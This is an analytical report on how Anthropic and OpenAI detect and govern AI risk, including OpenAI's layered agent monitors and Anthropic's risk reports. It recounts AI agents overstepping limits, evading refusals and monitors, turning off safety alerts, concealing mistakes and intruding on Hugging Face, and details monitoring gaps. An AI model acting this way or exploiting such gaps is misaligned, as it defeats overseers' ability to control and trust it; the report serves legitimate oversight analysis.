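The August report raised two ratings from "very low" to "low", for separate reasons. The rating for misaligned models rose because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic thinks its arguments might still support "very low". The other change corrects the February rating for weapons and follows from the missing filters. thezvi cites this correction as a further reason to distrust the misalignment ratings. The correction does show that Anthropic can be wrong about which of its safeguards are running, and its misalignment rating also relies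 on safeguards.

Although the correction was small, only one step on a verbal scale, anyone who relied on the February rating was relying on filters that did not run for 50,000 people, and could not have learned this from the report.

Anthropic also writes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The inference is reasonable, because if a fault this large can go unnoticed for eleven months, the absence of other known faults is weak evidence that none exist. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern, and objects less to the mistake than to how long such mistakes last and how widely they apply. He adds that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's filters, he would think it quite likely that they had found a place where the filters were not running, rather than a clever wording that defeated them.

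The August report describes other failures of this type. Filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of the training data failed to do so for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this only while investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model. In another case, agents were working outside the company's monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one of them deleted many jobs, probably by mistake.

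Counting the transcripts removed from each new set of training data might have exposed the first of these failures. To detect the second, Anthropic would have needed a register that covered its employees' use of agents. According to rud.is, the company's monitoring of stored records still does not cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. When The Next Web wrote about the report on August 15, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion eleven days later.

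### The contractors' access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the month the filter gap ended, Anthropic dealt with another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two weeks, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was not open to the public. The biological filters were not running on Mythos Preview on those platforms.

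Anthropic learned of this through an outside tip. It contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data. Anthropic reviewed the logs and rates the risk as low. thezvi also thinks weapons work is unlikely and would worry more that someone had collected the model's answers to train a competing model.

Anthropic took 90 minutes to act once it had detected the problem, while OpenAI's responders needed five and a half hours on July 19. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because a tip can tell a company what is wrong, while OpenAI's staff had to work out what their alert meant. Detection took Anthropic several weeks, and it might have taken much longer if nobody had come forward.

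The tip may have led Anthropic to examine the platforms more closely and find the missing filters, though neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports such a link. Outside tips are unlikely to reveal a gap like that. Another person could recognise that the contractors were using models they had not been assigned and report it, but the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms were, as far as anyone knows, mostly just doing their jobs.

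## OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents

OpenAI's employees use the company's AI agents to write and test software, and other AI models have monitored those agents since about October 2025. OpenAI described this monitoring in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion. It has since rebuilt the system twice, first after trouble with a model that could work alone for very long periods and again after the intrusion.

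### The monitor of March 2026

OpenAI's early monitor used one of the company's own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review employees' sessions with a coding agent within 30 minutes after they ended. The model read the conversation, the commands the agent had run, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out while it works. It then gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and staff investigated.

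*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports results from the monitor's first five months. The monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, or roughly seven a day and no more than one in 20,000 sessions. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately provoking the agents. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as an agent secretly pursuing its own plan.

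OpenAI concluded that its agents were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it found no sign that they had other aims. In one case, an agent kept trying to get around a refusal of access, and staff traced this to the wording of the agent's standing instructions. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

### Watching a whole task

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal use of a new model. The model was good at long, open-ended problems and had disproved a known conjecture in geometry. It also got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, in one case to publish results it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI's tests before internal release had not shown this behaviour.

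Many safeguards check one action at a time, but over a long task, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it midway, which the March monitor could not do. The employee who started the task gets an alert, reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue. That employee knows best what the task requires, which helps with false alarms, but also wants the task finished, so somebody else should decide when the failure is serious.

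To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model on a small set of tasks in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have tried to end every program the model had permission to end, but it timed out. The low rating seems to be based on the damage done, although the attempt matters more for early warning.

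OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. On the same day, its responders realised what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The intrusion does not contradict the report, because it came from evaluations on which no such monitor ran. thezvi, commenting on the July post, compares patching one problem after another to sitting on a time bomb. His complaint applies more to the models than to the monitors, since real incidents are the best material a company has for testing its monitors.

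### From a cheap screen to a person

The system that OpenAI described on October 29 spends little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. It has four layers, according to Diario TI. The one that uses the least computing power consists of activation probes, small programs that check for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI has set them to flag too much rather than too little, because a later layer can discard a false alarm but cannot catch a case it never receives. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, since it is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

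An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that two kinds of work skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer: the training of the most advanced models, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI is moving towards checking both at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer finds something, an investigative agent takes over the case. It can read the agent's entire history, look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. Security investigators look for incidents that may require someone to intervene, and alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the agent's record with network logs and other data before it alerts a person.

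In a hypothetical case, an agent connects to an unfamiliar address during an evaluation. The probes flag the activity, and the reviewer sees the connection but cannot tell whether the rules allow it. The investigator reads the agent's instructions and finds that they forbid outside connections. The network logs confirm that data left the company. When the person on duty gets the phone alert, they already have most of the information that OpenAI's June 27 responders had to work out for themselves.

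### Rare failures and false alarms

OpenAI needs several layers of monitoring because serious failures are rare, so even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 10 million agent sessions contain a real failure. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures and raises one false alarm per 10,000 sessions would produce 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A second stage that examines only the flagged sessions, keeping 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, would leave about 17 true alarms and 50 false ones.

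| | Real failures | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 18 | about 1,000 | about 2% |
| After the second stage | about 17 | about 50 | about 25% |

Someone who received the monitor's flags directly would read about 57 for each real failure, and would probably soon stop reading closely. After the second stage, they would read about four. The company misses one more failure this way, but it runs the resource-intensive examination on only about 1,000 sessions instead of 10 million.

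With a second stage, the company can also use a more sensitive monitor. If the monitor caught 95% of failures but raised ten false alarms per 10,000 sessions, staff would receive about 18 real failures and 500 false alarms. That is one more failure and 450 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile if a missed failure could do great harm, but may not be if nobody has time to read the flags.

The second stage may do worse than this in practice. If it runs on a model similar to the monitor, it may share the monitor's blind spots, and an agent's plausible excuse could mislead both.

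### What the monitors cover and whom they alert

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, the monitors cover every evaluation, every environment with tools and every run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. The Tribune reports that the monitors also cover all internal Codex traffic and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

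OpenAI had promised somewhat broader monitoring in August. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, it made monitoring mandatory for all training and evaluation with tools from the level of GPT-5.6 Sol upwards. In October, it claimed complete coverage only from Astra upwards. This matters because the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was comparable in scale to Sol, though the monitors may cover that sort of evaluation and miss only other work.

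Alerts for OpenAI's most urgent incidents, labeled P0, usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only alerts from training the most advanced models trigger pages at any hour. Other traffic triggers pages during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. According to Diario TI, there are too many false alarms to page people around the clock for everything.

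This is a sensible way to protect the people on call, but it leaves odd gaps. Unless OpenAI counts hacking evaluations as part of training, an alert like the one it needed in July could wait until morning. There is also a gap in internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 18 overview, explains that models used internally can reach the wider internet, staff messages and the company's code. OpenAI therefore relies more on real-time monitoring for internal use than during training, yet alerts about its coding agents, which make up a large part of that use, page nobody.

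OpenAI applies a lighter version of the system to customers' use. It monitors tool use by models whose hacking abilities OpenAI considers critically dangerous. It can pause a conversation and alert a business customer, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff.

### What employees give up

Monitoring on this scale means that software reads everything employees write to their coding agents. Tarre reports that OpenAI's answer to the privacy concern is that people see only the sessions that appear problematic, so automatic review spares staff a broader human review. False alarms weaken this argument a little. In the invented example, reviewers would open 50 harmless sessions along with the 17 real failures, though without the second stage they would open 1,000. Better sorting therefore reduces this intrusion on privacy as well as reviewers' workload.

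The later layers also examine more than the March monitor did, including an agent's entire history and network records. An employee who dislikes this could work in a private setup that the monitors do not cover. In March, most of the uncovered traffic came from custom or local setups. OpenAI did not suggest that privacy was the reason, but coverage could fall if staff came to see the monitors as a check on themselves. A written rule that nobody may use the records to judge an employee's performance would place little burden on the company.

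### What it costs

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much compute as running them. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute must be lower, because the company also uses compute for work it does not monitor. The estimate predates the October description, and the figure may have changed since.

Even so, the monitoring uses a lot of computing power for a company that never seems to have enough. thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had shifted a lot of its computing power to the new monitoring systems. A competitor that monitored less could use the same capacity for training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI held back some of its training that month.

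### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

To test whether the changes had helped, OpenAI reproduced the agents' recorded behaviour from the incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to stop the agents.

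OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI points out that no independent validation has appeared. The company had also improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so catching it is little evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure. OpenAI could learn more by testing the monitors on incidents it hadn't used to build them. It would also have to replay harmless work from the same weeks, because a monitor that flagged everything would pass any test made up only of failures.

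An early alert also does not guarantee an early response. In June, staff had the right explanation within a day and let the evaluation continue. The time of day would have mattered too. If the replay starts when agents were back on the internet, just after midnight UTC on July 8, the alert would have come at about 5:30 p.m. in San Francisco, when some of its intended recipients might have been on their way home.

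### The September detection

On September 20, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, while it strengthened the isolation.

This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody had prepared the monitors for that case. Before the new system, OpenAI had taken far longer to detect misconduct by its models. On September 16 it published six reports of such misconduct along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company investigates and discloses these cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of them. On May 15 an internal model used an access key without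 permission, and OpenAI found out ten days later. On July 18 another model wrote instructions to ignore its developers into its own work summaries, and this came to light 22 days later.

The improvement may be partly because this type of failure is easier to detect. Any connection from an isolated environment to the internet is wrong, and network logs can confirm it, while a strange sentence in a work summary is much harder to notice. The 18 minutes also cover only the time until a person started reading, not the time needed to decide what to do and stop the run.

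OpenAI responded quickly in September, stopping its most important work for a week and a half over what it described as limited internet access. In July, it had restarted its evaluations two days after finding that agents controlled a server. By September, the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what internet access could lead to, which probably explains the difference better than OpenAI's monitoring does.

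### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job needs an identification number from Control Room. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor orders a stop, Control Room records the job as ended and rejects any further requests from it. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

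If OpenAI's Control Room breaks down, all requests fail, a design engineers call "fail-closed". A fault in the safeguard can't be overlooked, because research stops until someone repairs it. At Anthropic, by contrast, the feedback platforms kept running for eleven months without their filters.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so most of the delay now comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI has removed the human decision for the clearest case, a model reaching the internet. If the monitors detect this, training work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November overview. For other critical alerts, the automatic stop OpenAI promised in August was still unfinished in October.

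Control Room could also supply the independent count for a daily reconciliation, because it knows of every research job that asks for output.

### A safety case for each kind of work

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring, in one instance after misreading a user's instruction. The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It promised additional reviews and stricter safety requirements (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026).

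The main organisational requirement is now the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular activity is safe enough. Operators of other dangerous technology, such as nuclear plants, already write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the training pause, argued that no frontier training run should continue without structured safety documentation. By November, researchers had to link every research job involving agents to an approved safety case.

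A safety case for monitoring has to support several separate claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six, including that monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the company can trust the monitors themselves. For a hacking evaluation, a daily count of jobs and checks could support the first of these claims, and planted failures could support the second. For the third, the team would have to show, among other things, that the agents under review have no permission to change the monitor.

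Such a document could have made a difference before the Hugging Face intrusion. Someone would have had to write down that no monitors ran on the hacking evaluations, and someone else would have had to approve that in writing. Executives might have signed anyway, if the New York Times is right that they had heard about the gap and put the release schedule first, but it would at least have been clear who was responsible.

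OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI's post of December 3, adds that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. An approval should therefore expire when a more capable model takes over the work, even if nothing else has changed.

### The failures nobody counts

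OpenAI does not know how much misconduct its monitors miss. In March it admitted that it could not yet confidently measure this share in everyday work, and the October post gives no numerical catch rates. As indirect evidence, OpenAI reports that the March monitor flagged every incident employees had reported on their own, along with others. But employees report only what they notice, so both they and the monitor may miss an agent that hides its misconduct well. The monitor also achieved a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI concedes that real work is harder in several respects.

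OpenAI can learn something about what the probes miss from the random 5% sample, but the sample is too small to catch those failures reliably. If the probes miss 20 failures, the sample will contain one of them on average, and there is a 36% chance that it contains none. When the sample does contain a failure, the reviewer still has to recognise it.

A company can measure more directly how many failures its monitors miss by creating the failures itself, because it then knows the total. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more failures than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitors' instructions for Sol. The company also gives auditor agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then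 checks whether its safeguards would detect the misbehavior. It wants these audits to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The audits seem the most promising of these methods, because the agents can find failures that no employee has thought of.

During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's monitors detected instructions to conceal mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the agents' work summaries. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 0.27%, according to Mediafax. The drop is hard to interpret because the monitors' miss rate is unknown. Astra may be more honest, or it may conceal things in ways the monitors do not recognise.

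### Reasoning that people can read

The reviewer and the investigators depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning. METR's tests showed that monitors catch far less without it, so OpenAI's monitoring could become much less effective if the reasoning stops reflecting what its models do.

If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to keep the misconduct out of its reasoning while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI observed this effect in earlier research, so when a monitor flags an example during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data.

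This protects the monitors, but an agent that cheats successfully still receives its reward. Training had sometimes rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour before the Hugging Face intrusion. A monitor that does not affect rewards cannot correct this, so people have to repair the tasks or stop the run. OpenAI writes in its December post that it tracks the monitors' flags during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is close to a risk indicator, though the post gives no threshold at which a pause becomes compulsory.

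Some newer models are also harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. In some tests, OpenAI found the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring, according to the safety document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters most, if it has not already. But he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

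His forecast may be too pessimistic for the system as a whole, because the activation probes and network logs do not rely on what a model writes. But OpenAI is still testing how well the probes recognise new kinds of misconduct, and the logs record only network traffic. If an agent secretly inserts an error into code, its reasoning may be the only evidence of its intent.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve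 human control* adds that it believes monitoring becomes harder as models improve. To apply such a threshold, developers would have to agree on how many failures a monitor may miss, and OpenAI has not yet published that figure for its own monitor.

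## Anthropic's risk reports, indicators and channels for staff concerns

Monitors like OpenAI's flag single events, sometimes within minutes. A developer also has to notice slower changes, such as a model approaching a dangerous capability or a safeguard becoming inadequate as models improve. Anthropic tracks these changes through periodic Risk Reports and measurements with thresholds, and employees have a channel for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy.

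The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, appears to be current.

In the rewrite, Anthropic separated its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its firmest promises are now about reporting and governance, and it promises to stop work only under certain conditions.

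### The reporting cycle

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities up to a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report, published on the 14th, covers the period up to July 15. Each report must cover every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. A model that does large-scale research entirely on its own always meets this threshold.

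If something went wrong the day after the coverage date and Anthropic took the full six months to publish its next report, the public might not hear of it for about seven months. New models have shorter deadlines. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater than any it has analysed publicly, so a slow internal assessment postpones the deadline.

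In each report, Anthropic must describe the dangers it considers, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, and how well its safeguards work. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The most useful requirement for early warning is that Anthropic disclose noteworthy past cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report, even temporarily, and discuss whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. The eleven months without biological filters are one such case, but Anthropic can disclose only the cases it has found.

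Anthropic usually decides to use a model internally well before the next Risk Report, and it now holds a formal review when it makes that decision. Models reviewed this way include Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release it. thezvi describes the review as much shorter than the one for a Risk Report. It consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and the evidence came largely from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 only where it had better controls. This review may matter more than the one for a Risk Report, which may come only after months of internal use.

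### Who approves a report and who reads it

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors.

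The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Otherwise, they learn of the chief executive's decision after it is made. They still receive the internal feedback, so they can see objections that management overruled. This is a good remedy for the habit of passing only good news upwards, if the directors read the feedback.

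One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves model releases under it and receives reports of breaches. Under the three lines model, a unit independent of management would check this work. Anthropic instead promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

Anthropic may remove passages from the public version of a risk report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. It must disclose each removal and tries to give a brief reason. Until July, all employees with regular clearance received the full report. Now at least 200 people must receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

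A full outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the omissions are that serious, and Anthropic counts on employees who have read the full report to object if those four are too lenient. Two hundred readers are probably enough for that, as long as some of them don't work on the models in question. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review at any time, but thezvi notes that it had not requested one for the August report.

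### How a risk indicator works

To set up a risk indicator, a company chooses a quantity to measure, sets a threshold, names an owner and decides in advance how to respond if the threshold is crossed. The table compares a simple hypothetical indicator with Anthropic's test for whether AI is speeding up AI research.

| Decision | Invented example | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of agent runs that attempt a forbidden connection | Pace at which AI capabilities improve overall |
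| Threshold | One run in 10,000 in any week | Twice the pace without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
| Owner | Head of agent security | Responsible Scaling Officer, as part of the whole policy |
| Response | Stop the runs the same day until someone has found the cause | Stronger security, logging and testing, with a delay under certain conditions |

The invented indicator leaves little room for dispute because a program can count the connections and the owner knows what to do. Anthropic's test is much harder to apply and concerns a much bigger danger. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for anyone's safeguards to keep up. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles.

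Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. A year at double pace would therefore bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

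Anthropic treats the doubling as a potential early warning. The danger itself, in a passage that thezvi quotes, is a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase within a year. At the baseline rate of ninefold a year, that would be roughly three to ten years of progress in one, since 9³ is 729 and 9¹⁰ is about 3.5 billion. The warning comes at two years of progress in one, which leaves little margin before the three-year lower end of that range.

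By the time its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished ambitious security projects and to be better than outside testers at finding weaknesses in its filters. By then it also plans to be assessing its models' behaviour systematically and keeping complete logs of its AI development, which AI systems will search for problems. It promises to delay development in only two situations: if it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot make a strong case for safety, or if all relevant competitors can make such a case and it has fallen behind them. It remains free to pause in other situations. thezvi doubts that the planned measures would be enough even if Anthropic completed them all, because better security does not prevent progress from being too fast or power from becoming too concentrated.

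### Has the pace doubled?

In August, Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress, The Next Web reported. Part of the evidence is an index that combines the results of many capability tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Opus models matched the trend from earlier progress, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes AI assistance did not cause this jump. That judgement matters because, under the policy, faster progress counts only if automation is a plausible cause.

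Anthropic uses a test called CoBench to assess whether models could replace its researchers. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems at the company that staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. If each new model gained eight points, as Model 2 did over Mythos Preview, the third model after Model 2 would pass that level. But Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, so a difference of a few points may mean very little.

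A real doubling in pace would take time to show up in an index. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a single measurement can be off by three points. Doubling the pace adds 1.25 points a month, so the change would take about three months to stand out. Anthropic can act sooner, because the threshold also applies if it expects a doubling.

The July revision made one kind of change harder to detect. Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. An invented example shows what this could mean:

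| Year | Index points from people's work | Index points from AI's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 45 |

In the third year AI contributes two thirds of the progress, but the total has not changed. The total passes 30, twice the baseline, only in the fifth year, and by then the pace has tripled. Anthropic answers that the offsetting slowdown might continue, in which case progress would not accelerate at all. This is possible, but thezvi finds it hard to reconcile the steady trend with the amount of work AI now does, and suggests that progress may also be getting harder in other ways. A company in this situation would want a second indicator for AI's share of the work, with a threshold well below full replacement.

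### Tests that have become too easy

A test stops being informative when models score close to the maximum. If one model scores 97% and the next 98%, the second could be slightly better or far better. By February, this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not consider adequate support.

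On February 10, Anthropic (2026) had already written on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. A survey of staff has some value, since the people who work with a model every day know where it fails. But 16 people is a very small sample, and they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer.

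Anthropic tries to keep CoBench difficult by leaving out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. It will have to select problems again as models improve, and each new selection changes what a given score means. To keep scores comparable over a long period, a company would also have to run old models on each new selection.

### Thresholds that change between reports

On February 10, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out a threshold called AI R&D-4, which concerned a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy no longer contained it. The remaining threshold requires replacing the entire research staff or doubling progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities, and in July it added the rule about constant or slowing progress.

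Under the old AI R&D-4 threshold, the main requirement relevant to early warning was that Anthropic write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed it. The Risk Reports now contain such a case anyway, so Anthropic lost less by dropping the threshold than it might seem, but it no longer has an intermediate threshold before full automation. The current policy says "it may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds with less demanding measures, which is roughly what AI R&D-4 was.

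In May, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace the rare human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says this better reflects the danger it has in mind. thezvi accepts replacing experts as the main scenario but worries that the company will overlook other ways a model could help.

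In an older and smaller case, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. The explanation is plausible and the delay did no harm, but Anthropic still relaxed its own deadline after missing it.

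In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz objects that a policy its author can change at any time rests on trust and amounts to a plan rather than a set of commitments. In his commentary on the August report, he expects developers to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous. He would allow changes but wants a much higher bar for them, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. A commitment made in advance is supposed to keep a company from making excuses when a release is at stake.

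Anthropic's case is strongest for the AI research threshold. The old wording was ambiguous, and even thezvi finds the new version acceptable. But readers of the February and August reports cannot easily tell how much closer the models have come to the thresholds, because the thresholds have changed too. When statistical offices change a series, they publish the old and new versions side by side for a while. Anthropic could likewise state in each report whether its current models would have crossed the earlier thresholds. This would take little effort and would make it much easier to spot a change that is convenient for the company.

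### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's argument for its misalignment rating, which it raised in August, divides the risk by source: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each source, the risk is

probability that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

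With invented figures of a 2% probability, 1,000 units of harm and safeguards that miss 10%, the risk is 2 units. If the safeguards miss 50% instead, the risk from the same model rises to 10. So a company that discovers holes in its safeguards has good reason to raise its rating, even if it has learned nothing new about the model's aims.

thezvi finds such a hole in the cybersecurity tests that prompted the change. The models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its old records after the events at OpenAI. He also objects to the assumption that safeguards would probably limit the harm from broad, unknown misalignment. If it is still unknown, then the safeguards have already missed it.

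Anthropic describes the risk in words rather than numbers, and thezvi notes that the words seem to have no strict definitions. The company chose "low" because it had become less certain. It thinks "very low" might still be justified, but this is hard to reconcile with its "low" rating for deliberately created misalignment, which is only one part of the total risk. thezvi leans towards "medium". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

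In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that it has no consensus on how likely the worst effects of automated research are. A range of estimates from named groups of staff would show directors how much staff disagree, which a single word such as "low" hides.

Anthropic also had its model Claude review the misalignment assessment, and published the review in the report. One of its criticisms is that developers who know what the company's behavioural tests will measure may end up improving the test results rather than the models' behaviour. The review cites research transcripts about deceptive models that ended up in Anthropic's training data. Models trained on these transcripts may behave differently in tests that resemble them.

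A model is a useful critic of a very long report because it can read all of it and has no career to protect, but it is also one of the things being assessed. The policy states that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and calls for very careful checks on whether they have manipulated the evidence. Until then, a model's approval should count for little, but its criticisms are worth following up because people can verify them.

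### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees who suspect that Anthropic is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it by name or anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a member of the board must be among the recipients. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who approves the Risk Reports together with the officer.

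Anthropic must investigate reports promptly, correct any problems and keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may also inform the public. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. It also promises that no contract will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

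The details are in a separate policy, which appears to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, as well as employees and directors. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. In March, Anthropic published a revised version of the policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is probably the most useful addition, because someone who notices something odd often doesn't know whether it breaks a rule, and making a formal accusation is a big step.

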